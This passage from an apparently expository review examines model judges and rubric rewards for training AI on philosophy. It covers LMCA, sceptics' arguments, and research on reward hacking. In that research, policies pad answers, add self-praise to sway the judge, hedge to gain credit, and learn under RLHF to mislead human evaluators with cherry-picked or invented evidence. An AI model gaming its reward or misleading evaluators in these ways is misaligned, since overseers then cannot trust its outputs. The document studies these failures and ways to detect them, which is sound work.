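- ACCoRD, with 20%, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another. For example, a model should not think "A and B" more probable than A alone. The index uses 567 such checks, all approved by people.
- DTBench, also with 20%, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about choices in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or in which it deals with copies of itself.

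Random guessing scores 0. As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because experts' ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge would reach only about 85 on LMCA. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and they loosely expect LMCA to stop separating the best models by about August 2027.

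The index doesn't directly measure how good a judge a model is. It includes tests of consistency about probabilities and decision-theory puzzles, and doing well on those doesn't make a model good at telling which of two objections works. Opus 5's index score of 73.6 only shows that its LMCA score is between about 56 and the ceiling, since a model with full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench would still need about 56 on LMCA to reach that score.

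The LMCA score in the index also differs from the ranking error. It is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results. A correlation is 1 when the model's ratings rise in exact proportion to the experts'. The correlation is calculated over the whole dataset, so a judge scores higher if it recognises that critiques of one position are mostly better than critiques of another. GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so the ranking error is a better guide to how a judge would perform as a reward.

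### Grading new arguments

LMCA can also test how well a model argues. For example, after experts have rated three critiques of a position, one model writes a fourth. A second model then rates it, given the rubric, the position and the three critiques with their ratings. Cooper and colleagues say that this gives fairly accurate ratings. They hope to add models' own arguments to the index, which currently covers only how well models judge.

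If a model's new critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument blamed the premise about her beliefs, the grader would have an expert's rating of 0 for nearly the same objection. Comparing the two objections is much easier than the task Opus 4 failed. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models compare a critique with an expert's far better than they judge it unaided. The rated critiques include failures as well as successes, so they show the grader which tempting objections don't work, whereas a reference answer shows only a good objection. If the new critique made a point that none of the three rated critiques had made, the grader would have only the experts' general standards to apply.

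Developers could turn this grading method into a reward by having a policy write critiques of LMCA's positions. They would have at most 560 prompts, far fewer than the 20,000 that Gunjal and colleagues used in medicine, and any position they trained on would no longer be a fair test. The fine-tuned judge doesn't need to see rated examples, so it could grade objections to any essay, but nobody has checked its ratings on positions very different from those in LMCA.

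Both methods would train a policy to write objections. Writing an essay on free will also requires developing a view, which LMCA has no ratings for. A developer might grade the essay by how much the best objections weaken it, but would need a model that can find those objections.

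## The case against model judges in philosophy

Finding the best objections to an essay is philosophical work, and sceptics doubt that developers can train a model to do it when developers can't reliably tell good philosophy from bad. Most of these sceptics are discussing a larger plan for AI systems to take over AI safety research, including its philosophical parts, but their arguments apply to any reward that a model judge gives to a philosophical text.

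The case against model judges in philosophy consists of four independent claims: judging philosophy may be as hard as writing it; nobody can state the method that good philosophy follows; today's graders may not represent what people would endorse after reflection; and current training may be damaging models' ability to think about open questions.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

A judge is most useful when it can recognise work that is better than what the policy usually produces. Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, was optimistic about the company's plan for making AI systems do what people intend, partly because he thought evaluating work is easier than producing it. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) gives examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. A programmer who is told which line of code fails, and on which input, can check the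 claim more easily than they could find the bug. Leike mentions cryptography as an exception, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, but claims the principle holds for academic research.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, asked in a comment on the 2022 post whether the plan would also require automating philosophy. Leike replied that he was less optimistic about philosophy than about technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate and he wasn't sure that evaluating it was always easier than generating it. He gave the example of a charismatic manifesto, written by an AI, that looks very persuasive and is very difficult to refute. He found this much easier to imagine than an equally persuasive false claim about mathematics, algorithms or data.

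Leike also doubted that preventing the worst outcomes would require solving many new philosophical problems. Dai answered that even a few could be a big problem. He asked Leike how likely training AI in philosophy was to work, to clearly fail, or to seem to work while persuasive but wrong arguments fooled people.

The last outcome is the most worrying for a model judge. Suppose that 10% of a policy's essays are sound and 5% are manifestos whose mistakes the judge can't find. The judge gives both kinds top marks and the rest low marks, and training continues until every essay gets top marks. If training favours both kinds equally, the share of sound essays rises to about two thirds, which is a large improvement. But the share of manifestos rises to about a third, and the judge can't reduce it because all the essays already get top marks. People who check a few essays and find most of them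 excellent might trust the rest.

The example also shows that a judge can help even if evaluating philosophy is no easier than writing it, as long as the judge keeps picking the better of two essays more than half the time.

For hard tasks, Leike proposes having one model point out possible flaws in another's work while a person checks whether they are real. This works if people can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out. A programmer can run the code on the input that supposedly breaks it, and some philosophical arguments allow a similar test. For instance, a simple counterexample defeats the weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, and the raters agreed almost perfectly about that critique.

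Some objections to utilitarianism rely on intuitions about the trolley problem, and a reader who lacks those intuitions has nothing to check. A manifesto may also have dozens of steps that each look reasonable. Agreement among LMCA's raters is good evidence that people can judge short critiques of short texts, but weaker evidence that they can judge a manifesto.

### A method nobody can state

In the same exchange, Dai worried about relying on AI to do philosophy without understanding what philosophical reasoning or progress consists of. The study of these questions is called *metaphilosophy*. Dai thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. A scientist can explain why an experiment should change someone's mind, but it is harder to explain in general why a thought experiment should.

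Dai has argued elsewhere that solving problems about values seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, one that shows the right way to reflect on such topics so convincingly that everyone ends up agreeing. Without this, the author of a rubric can ask whether an essay defines its terms and answers an objection, but can't say what the essay must do to bring anyone closer to the truth about free will. Philosophers from different traditions may not even share a standard. One who wants explicit premises and one who starts from a close description of experience may each deny that the other's work is philosophy.

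Dai thinks people readily accept bad philosophical ideas but, over the long run, have some mysterious way of making progress together. He also worries that AI could make people more likely to accept bad ideas and disrupt the way they make progress, leading them to conclusions they would not have reached on their own. A gold judge can't rule this out, because developers would need the method they lack to show that its verdicts were right.

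Rohin Shah, responding to Dai's *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, called the problem real but wasn't sure how important it was. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog says the biggest part of the challenge is that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, but gives reasons to think AI could still do good philosophy, without claiming that success is guaranteed.

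The best reply to Dai is that a judge may not need a stated method. Most people can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks, and a model can learn grammar from examples. A model might learn to judge arguments from experts' ratings in the same way, and a few hundred such ratings roughly halved one judge's ranking error on LMCA. But speakers' shared usage decides what is grammatical, whereas experts who agree that an argument works can all be wrong, and a judge trained on their ratings would learn their mistakes.

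The philosopher Dan Kaufman doubts that philosophy has a body of truths for a method to find. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (August 2026), he argues that credible disagreement has lasted for millennia on every significant philosophical subject, and that theories return after their supposed refutation. He thinks philosophy is much closer to literature than to science, so it matters whose voice and outlook a work expresses. If he is right, a judge that measured argumentative quality perfectly would still miss much of what makes philosophy worth reading.

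Readers of his post objected. One pointed out that whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning were once philosophical questions. Questions on which people make lasting progress tend to become part of a science, so those still called philosophical are the ones without an accepted answer.

Another reader, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophy accumulates results about arguments even when it doesn't settle which theory is true. For example, behaviourism holds that being in pain is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Philosophers still disagree about the nature of the mind, but they know that behaviourists have to answer this case. A judge could learn results like this, which would help it rate familiar objections. Jimenez-Cordero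 expects AI to excel at trying objections against a theory until one works, but the judge would still have to recognise it.

### What people would endorse on reflection

Even a judge that predicted experts' ratings perfectly might reward the wrong thing. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems need to be good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection. He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some philosophical questions, especially in ethics, may have no answer that is right independently of people.

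In his account, much of philosophy involves extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People know roughly what "wrong" means in everyday life, and then have to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are wrong. They compare their reactions to particular cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together, a state philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. Different people might extend the concept differently, and perhaps no extension is uniquely correct, but people still care which one an AI uses. Teaching an AI to reason as they do may therefore be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics.

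Graders can only give the opinions they have now. A grader who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might give an essay against it a low mark, then change her mind a year later. A judge model trained on many such ratings learns to predict graders' first reactions, which may differ from what they would think after a long argument.

Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He worries more about disposition because he expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability eventually. Similarly, a judge model might be capable of identifying the flaw in a popular objection, but if its training rewards it for matching graders who like the objection, it will learn to rate the objection highly.

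He also explains why philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects with no quick experiments. Researchers can practise grading forecasts on questions whose outcomes are now known, but philosophy, and above all ethics, never provides that kind of feedback. Tracking which ethical views become more popular doesn't show which are right.

Asking people isn't always enough either. Carlsmith's main example is an advanced AI trying to work out whether a way of influencing someone counts as manipulation. The AI may know that the person will give opposite answers depending on how it phrases the question, so choosing a phrasing raises the same question about manipulation. An essay can similarly persuade its grader to adopt a standard that the essay happens to meet.

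Other parts of Carlsmith's essay are more hopeful. He doesn't think an AI's concepts have to match people's exactly, since two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both behave honestly when it matters. Many philosophical mistakes do little harm, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to judge that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People can also put off many hard questions until better AI can help, though he thinks manipulation is more urgent because even the AI helping them could manipulate them.

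He adds that a concept only has to withstand the pressure an AI actually puts on it, and that an AI puts less pressure on honesty if it isn't trying to be as honest as possible. This is less reassuring when a judge's score is the reward, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the highest score it can find.

Carlsmith recommends collecting examples from the best human philosophers, especially of people reasoning through real decisions rather than writing academic papers. He suggests training related skills, such as logic and the calibration of good forecasters, and using the best human evaluators before trying to surpass them with AI help. He also proposes studying how models change their views when they reflect, and inspecting how they reason. Expert ratings like LMCA's can serve as a starting point for this programme, as long as developers don't treat them as the final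 standard.

A judge model that enforces today's standards may make it harder to move beyond them. Notes to an interview by Forethought raise the possibility that selecting against moral reasoning that looks weird to people could lock in something mediocre. A strange conclusion may be a mistake or a discovery, and a judge trained on people's current reactions would tend to mark down both.

### Whether training damages open-ended thinking

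*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (August 2026) is about the model being trained rather than the judge. It suggests that a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before heavy training on verifiable rewards might do better philosophy than the finished model, for three reasons.

- Training may narrow the range of ideas a model produces, so that asking it many times yields fewer distinct thoughts.
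- It discourages admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so guessing always pays. In philosophy the best answer may be that nobody knows or that the question is confused.
- It may make writing formulaic and full of jargon in ways that are hard to notice.

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from mathematics and code. Trained models do better than untrained ones with one attempt per problem, but in some studies the untrained models solve more problems when they have many attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and training raises its success on one to 90% but lowers it on the other to 0%. With many attempts, the untrained model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

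| Model | Average chance of solving a problem in one attempt | Average chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The result comes from particular open models and benchmarks, and other researchers report that longer, better-controlled training increases the number of problems a model can solve. In 2022, before this kind of training became common, researchers had already noticed that models trained on human preferences gave less varied answers. Part of any fall in variety is the loss of bad answers.

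The evidence on guessing comes from two OpenAI models. On factual questions about people, o3 made up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. But recalling facts isn't philosophy, and the two models may differ in more than the amount of this training. The essay identifies no test that compares checkpoints on open-ended thinking, so its main claim is still a hypothesis.

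There are reasons to doubt that training on verifiable rewards makes models worse at philosophy. It also teaches them to sustain a long argument and check its steps, which philosophy needs. It may make unusual ideas less likely without removing them, since asking for several different answers brings back some of the variety. General-purpose models have also become better at rating arguments on LMCA since late 2024, while developers were training them heavily on verifiable rewards. But that improvement is in judging arguments, not having new ideas, and it could have happened despite some damage.

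*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes a different way training could do harm. A model trained to be certain that its values are right might suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on them. As a judge, it would probably underrate good objections to those values.

Even if an earlier checkpoint has more ideas, someone still has to find the good ones, and with essays, unlike mathematics, that takes a judge. The checkpoint essay warns against using a model judge to train for philosophical quality, because the training would pull the policy towards what the judge already believes and narrow the policy's ideas again.

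The essay proposes that philosophers grade the best of many samples by whether the model noticed a trap in the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. For example, a question might ask which moral theory is correct, as if philosophers had settled the matter. Researchers could start with open models that are available in several versions, from before and after training on reasoning.

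### Disputes that evidence can settle

Nobody can run an experiment to find out what people would believe after ideal reflection. But much of the disagreement about model judges concerns facts that researchers can test:

- whether policies trained against a judge learn to write longer, more hedged or more eloquent texts instead of better arguments
- whether stronger judges or better rubrics prevent this
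- whether rubrics favour particular philosophical or ethical positions
- whether comparing a text with a reference answer penalises good arguments that the reference lacks
- how much experts disagree about the same argument, and whether their disagreement reflects noise or different standards
- whether models trained on philosophical or moral argument get better at it on tests they didn't train against

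## Length, hedging and eloquence

A policy can make an essay on free will longer, more cautious or more fluent without improving its argument. If a judge rewards any of these changes, training will push the policy towards them, and they are usually easier to learn than better reasoning.

### Length

Rubrics favor longer responses because most criteria check whether the response contains something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts by what a judge has to look for. Criteria that check for the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a format carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether a claim is true, or whether the response avoids something, carried 8.6%. The researchers point out that a rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead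 or ramble. The imbalance is milder in the doctors' criteria in HealthBench, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

Suppose a rubric for the free-will essay has 20 equally weighted criteria, of which 18 ask whether the essay includes something and two ask whether it avoids a fault. A short essay that includes eight of the items and avoids both faults scores 10 out of 20. The policy then adds five paragraphs that touch on five more items, but one paragraph wanders off the subject, which is one of the two faults. The longer essay scores 14 out of 20, although a reader might prefer the short one.

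Mahmoud and colleagues' policy met 27.6% of the presence criteria before training and 42.5% after it, while its success rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the weights, the improvement added roughly 13 points of reward and the decline subtracted about 0.2. The responses became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

The researchers also asked three leading models to compare the trained policy's medical answers with the untrained policy's. With the rubric, the models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The trained policy's advantage therefore came from the rubric,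 not from a general preference for longer answers. However, asking the models to rate conciseness may have made them stricter than a judge that gives only one overall mark.

Judges without rubrics can favour length too. In a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, a policy trained on a reward model built from readers' votes on Stack Exchange learned to write long answers of lower quality, according to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Jia and colleagues' policy also wrote longer responses when trained on single scores. But the policy in *Autorubric* wrote responses a third shorter, so the drift towards length depends on the judge and the criteria.

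Some of the extra text praises the response itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model earned a reward of 1 if the judge decided that its response met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. Early in the experiments, it began adding sentences that called its response perfect or said it had followed all the instructions. This probably works because the judge reads those claims along with the response it is checking. An all-or-nothing reward also strengthens the incentive, since a sentence that changes one doubtful verdict can raise the reward from 0 to 1.

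He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd extras, such as long self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. They report that this solved the problem, and that self-praise and overlong responses came back when they removed the criteria. They give examples but no rates, so it is hard to say how common the habit was or how much reward it earned.

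A model can write an essay that promises to answer the strongest objection, discusses it for a paragraph, and concludes that it fails without showing why. A judge checking whether the essay answers the objection might give it credit. Mahmoud and colleagues examined about 53,000 cases in which the judge used for training gave credit and all three stronger models did not. In 21% of them, the response was on the right topic but did not make the precise claim the criterion required.

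### Hedging

A good hedge helps the reader judge how sure to be. "Compatibilism works only if a person could have wanted something different" states a condition the reader can examine. "The question of free will is complex, and this essay cannot settle it" is true of every essay on the subject, and the writer risks nothing by including it.

Judges may have reasons both to punish and to reward hedges. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive. A reward model trained on people's choices can learn this preference and mark down an essay that admits doubt. Right-or-wrong rewards have a similar effect because they favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

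Rubrics can encourage hedging. Many include safety criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that a policy can satisfy these by adding standard disclaimers. The same judges can also overlook missing qualifications. In another 17% of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the response made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required.

A policy could satisfy both pressures by stating its main claim with full confidence, which would score well with a judge that penalizes doubt, and adding a general disclaimer at the end, which would earn the points for caution. The reader would still not know which step of the argument is uncertain. This is a prediction. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest disclaimers as one plausible way for a policy to gain reward without getting better, but their experiments did not vary hedging on its own.

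Hedging also protects an essay from criticism, because a judge that lists faults before scoring will find fewer of them in an essay that claims less. An essay arguing that people have free will has to defend that view, but one arguing that there may be some sense in which they do has almost nothing to defend. If both get the same credit for their conclusions, training will favour the hedged essay.

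### Eloquence

A reward model trained on people's choices learns to give high scores to arguments that sound right, because people often can't check whether they are right. Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers to test whether training on such rewards makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one, the model read a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

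They trained three policies. Two answered questions about stories, one trained with a general reward model based on users' choices between chatbot responses and the other with one based on human verdicts on arguments of this kind. The third wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code. Then 35 people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each.

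| Task and reward | Change in outputs people accepted | Change in wrong outputs people accepted | People's error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | +23.5 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | +24.1 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | +18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show the same failures becoming more convincing. The trained models defended wrong answers by cherry-picking evidence, inventing evidence, and making arguments that were consistent but false or that contained subtle causal errors. People also became more confident in their wrong verdicts.

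Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found serious problems in the experiment's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment, it gave the same letter, "A" or "B", about 98% of the time.

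They then trained a newer model with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, and had the newer one reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two policies, although the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

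The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about training in which the judge and the policy can both find the right answer. It may be more relevant to philosophy, where nobody can look up the answer. A reward model that has never seen the story can judge an argument only by how plausible it sounds, and a weak judge reading an essay on free will is in a similar position. But a good judge can check whether each step of the essay follows from the last, whereas the reward model could not check claims about a story it had not seen. How far a policy drifts towards eloquence probably depends on how well its judge checks the reasoning.

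de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, give some evidence that models check arguments badly while arguing persuasively. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In 28 of the debates with people, GPT-4 Turbo followed a set of formal debating rules. About 11% of the participants in those debates said that they had changed their minds, which is only about three people. Participants rated the model's persuasive skill 3.8 out of 5.

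Five professional annotators then marked the arguments in the transcripts, for instance on whether a speaker gave reasons and whether the reasons supported the claim. Four other models did the same. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6. De Wynter and Yuan call this near chance, which is fair for the lowest figures but not for GPT-4o's 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant.

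The models' most common mistake was to mark an argument as giving no reasons when the annotators usually found some. The models also chose a winner that conflicted with their own scores for the arguments 41% of the time, compared with 27% for the annotators. A policy trained on verdicts like these would learn little about giving reasons.

The study is small, and newer models are better at rating arguments on LMCA. The models that debated were also different from the models that judged, so the study doesn't show that the same model can debate but not judge. Tests with reworded LMCA critiques suggest that a judge can ignore some surface features. But rewording mostly preserves a text's examples and the order of its points, which also contribute to eloquence.

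### LMCA's rubric as a reward

Cooper and colleagues wrote their rubric for people to use in rating critiques, not as a training reward. The effects of its rules in training are therefore inferred here, and the figures below are illustrative.

The rules about failed objections would matter most. Under the rubric, adding a failed objection to a critique that refutes a position's essential claim doesn't change the product of centrality and strength. Even if 90% of a critique consists of wrong arguments, one correct argument should generally earn the same product as it would alone. This makes sense for measuring how much trouble a position is in, since one fatal objection is enough to refute a theory. But as a reward, it would encourage a policy to try every objection it can think of.

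Suppose each objection a policy writes has an independent 20% chance of completely refuting the position, and the objections that fail contain nothing true. The rubric gives a complete refutation 0.5 instead of 1 if the text is unclear and full of mistakes, and the last column applies this discount to every critique with several objections.

| Objections in the critique | Average centrality × strength | Average correctness | Average overall rating |
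|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Scoring correctness doesn't discourage extra objections, because each new one is as likely to be right as the first. The single-issue rating falls from 1 to 0, but Cooper and colleagues treat it separately from the measures of quality. The discount on the overall rating halves the reward for a successful refutation, but ten objections still earn more than twice as much as one. With this discount, a critique with one objection scores higher than a critique with five only if the policy's objections succeed at least about half the time. Each extra objection also gives a model judge another chance to credit one that fails.

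Wordiness would lower a critique's score only slightly. Raters count text as dead weight only if it makes no argument, clarifies nothing and gives no relevant information. An extra sentence explaining a point doesn't normally count, and neither does a bad argument, so a critique with ten objections could have no dead weight. Empty phrases do count, such as a complaint that a position ignores the complexity of an issue without naming anything it ignores. Rambling can also lower the overall rating, though the rubric doesn't specify how much rambling alone lowers it.

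Hedging a conclusion would raise its correctness score without lowering its strength score. A critique that says a premise "may not hold" and gives three reasons gets the same strength and centrality scores as one that says the premise "is wrong" for the same reasons. But if a rater thinks the premise is 40% likely to be false, the confident critique earns about 0.4 for correctness and the cautious one nearly 1. A policy trained on these ratings would learn to hedge even when it had decisive reasons, and readers could no longer tell from its wording how strong those reasons were.

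The rubric gives little or no credit for unsupported hedges, such as vaguely warning that a policy might have downsides or calling a plausible claim unjustified without saying why. A model trained on it would therefore have to give reasons before softening a conclusion, which is a better habit than adding disclaimers.

Hedging would earn more reward if a developer used the ratings to grade an essay by how well it withstands objections. One example in the rubric is the position that AI systems may be very dangerous because they can remember everything. The critique is that remembering everything doesn't *necessarily* make a system dangerous, and it includes a description of a system that remembers everything but isn't dangerous. The critique gets a very low centrality rating because the position is not that all such systems are dangerous. That rating is fair, but an essay could score highly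 by claiming so little that no objection applies.

Vagueness would also help such an essay, because a critique has to refute every equally plausible reading to score well. A policy that wrote critiques would have less reason to be vague, because vague critiques would lose marks for clarity and perhaps for strength.

The rubric favors eloquence least. Confident wording doesn't raise the strength score, and remarks about the other writer's tone usually count as dead weight. Clarity depends on whether a reader can eventually work out exactly what the text means, so a dense but rigorous proof can get full marks. Vivid examples may still have an advantage, because a well-told case may affect both the rater's own intuition and their guess about what the average person would find intuitive.

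Good writing can also raise the overall rating directly. The bonus is small, but GRPO can magnify it when it divides by the standard deviation. If a policy writes four critiques that argue equally well and only one is better written, the policy will learn only about style from that group. A developer could avoid this by using only centrality and strength as the reward, but that reward would not penalize the critiques with ten objections for the nine that fail.

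## Whether better judges or better rubrics stop the gaming

When a policy games its reward, the right fix may be a better judge or a better rubric, depending on what went wrong. A judge may credit an essay on free will with answering an objection that the essay only mentions, which a more careful judge would catch. But if an essay meets every criterion and makes a false claim that no criterion covers, even a perfect judge will give it full marks.

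In 2026, several research groups trained policies against one judge and checked them with another to see how much gaming each kind of error causes and which remedies reduce it. They worked mostly in medicine and science, and none tested philosophical arguments.

### Errors of the judge and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All the judges scored the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in scores came from the judges.

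Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

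By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the policy's new credits. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while a policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Under the weak judge, the rejected share also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

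The strong judge made about one seventh as many of these mistakes, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. The most common, about a third of the total, was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. For example, if a criterion requires an essay to state an objection and answer it, a judge might accept an essay that only states the objection. Splitting the criterion in two would probably help.

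However, a stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the medical answers of the policy trained against the strong judge, but judges without it preferred the untrained policy's answers, as they did in all four runs. On the seven-point scale used by the judges without a rubric, training against the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. Training against the strong judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. The stronger judge therefore reduced the drop by more than half in medicine and about four fifths in science. The remaining drop came from gaps in the rubric and the strong judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

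### A warning sign that needs no second judge

A panel of three large models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the *self-internalization gap*, a measure that uses only the policy.

1. The software puts the rubric in the policy's prompt and has the policy write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts.
2. It calculates how probable the policy finds each word of those responses when it can see the rubric.
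3. It calculates the same thing with the rubric removed from the prompt.
4. It takes the logarithms of the probabilities, averages each set, and subtracts:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Suppose the policy gives each word a probability of 0.50 when it sees the rubric and 0.40 when it doesn't. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A policy that has learned to meet the criteria without seeing them writes almost the same way in both cases, so its gap is near zero. If it starts to rely on tricks, its writing without the rubric becomes less like its writing with it, and the gap widens again.

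In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's reward kept rising until about the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

The measure works in medicine because the policy can write a good answer once it has a list of what to include. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained policy scored 0.75 from the panel on medical questions, higher than the trained policy ever scored without it. A philosophy rubric might require the essay's central inference to be sound, and a small policy given this criterion may still be unable to meet it. The gap would then shrink as the policy learned to reproduce its own weak attempts. The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how closely the policy's ordinary writing resembles what it writes with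 that rubric in its prompt.

### When the gaming starts

A judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one known bias at a time to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on HealthBench, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. The judge gave each response a rubric score, called the *clean* score. A second judge, using the same model, looked for one feature, such as certain words, a blessing, praise of the response itself or a fixed format. If it found the feature, the reward increased by 0.5.

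The policy gamed the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of the gaming to when the reward diverged from the clean score and the feature became common among high-scoring responses. They also used an *odds ratio* to compare how often successful and unsuccessful responses contained the feature during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful responses.

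| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which gaming started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

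In both tasks, the policy discovered a rewarded feature sooner when the feature was correlated with good work from the start. One explanation is that training reinforces the feature along with the good work until the feature is common enough for the bonus to reinforce it on its own. If well-argued essays also tend to be eloquent, a policy would discover a judge's bias toward eloquence early.

Most features spread quickly once gaming had started. The fixed format spread slowly, probably because it was hard to write. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The size of the bonus had little effect on how fast a feature spread.

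Gaming also made the policy worse at its task. On HealthBench the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of responses, some policies that had learned to game scored no worse than before, so a general benchmark can miss the damage.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for gaming in training logs. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step where it began. Across the six runs, the best version was off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70, and simpler monitors that checked one step at a time failed to notice gaming in three of the runs. Every run contained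 gaming, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features are also easy to find by searching the text. A subtler shortcut, such as shifting the meaning of "free" halfway through an essay, would be harder to count.

### Judges that reason before scoring

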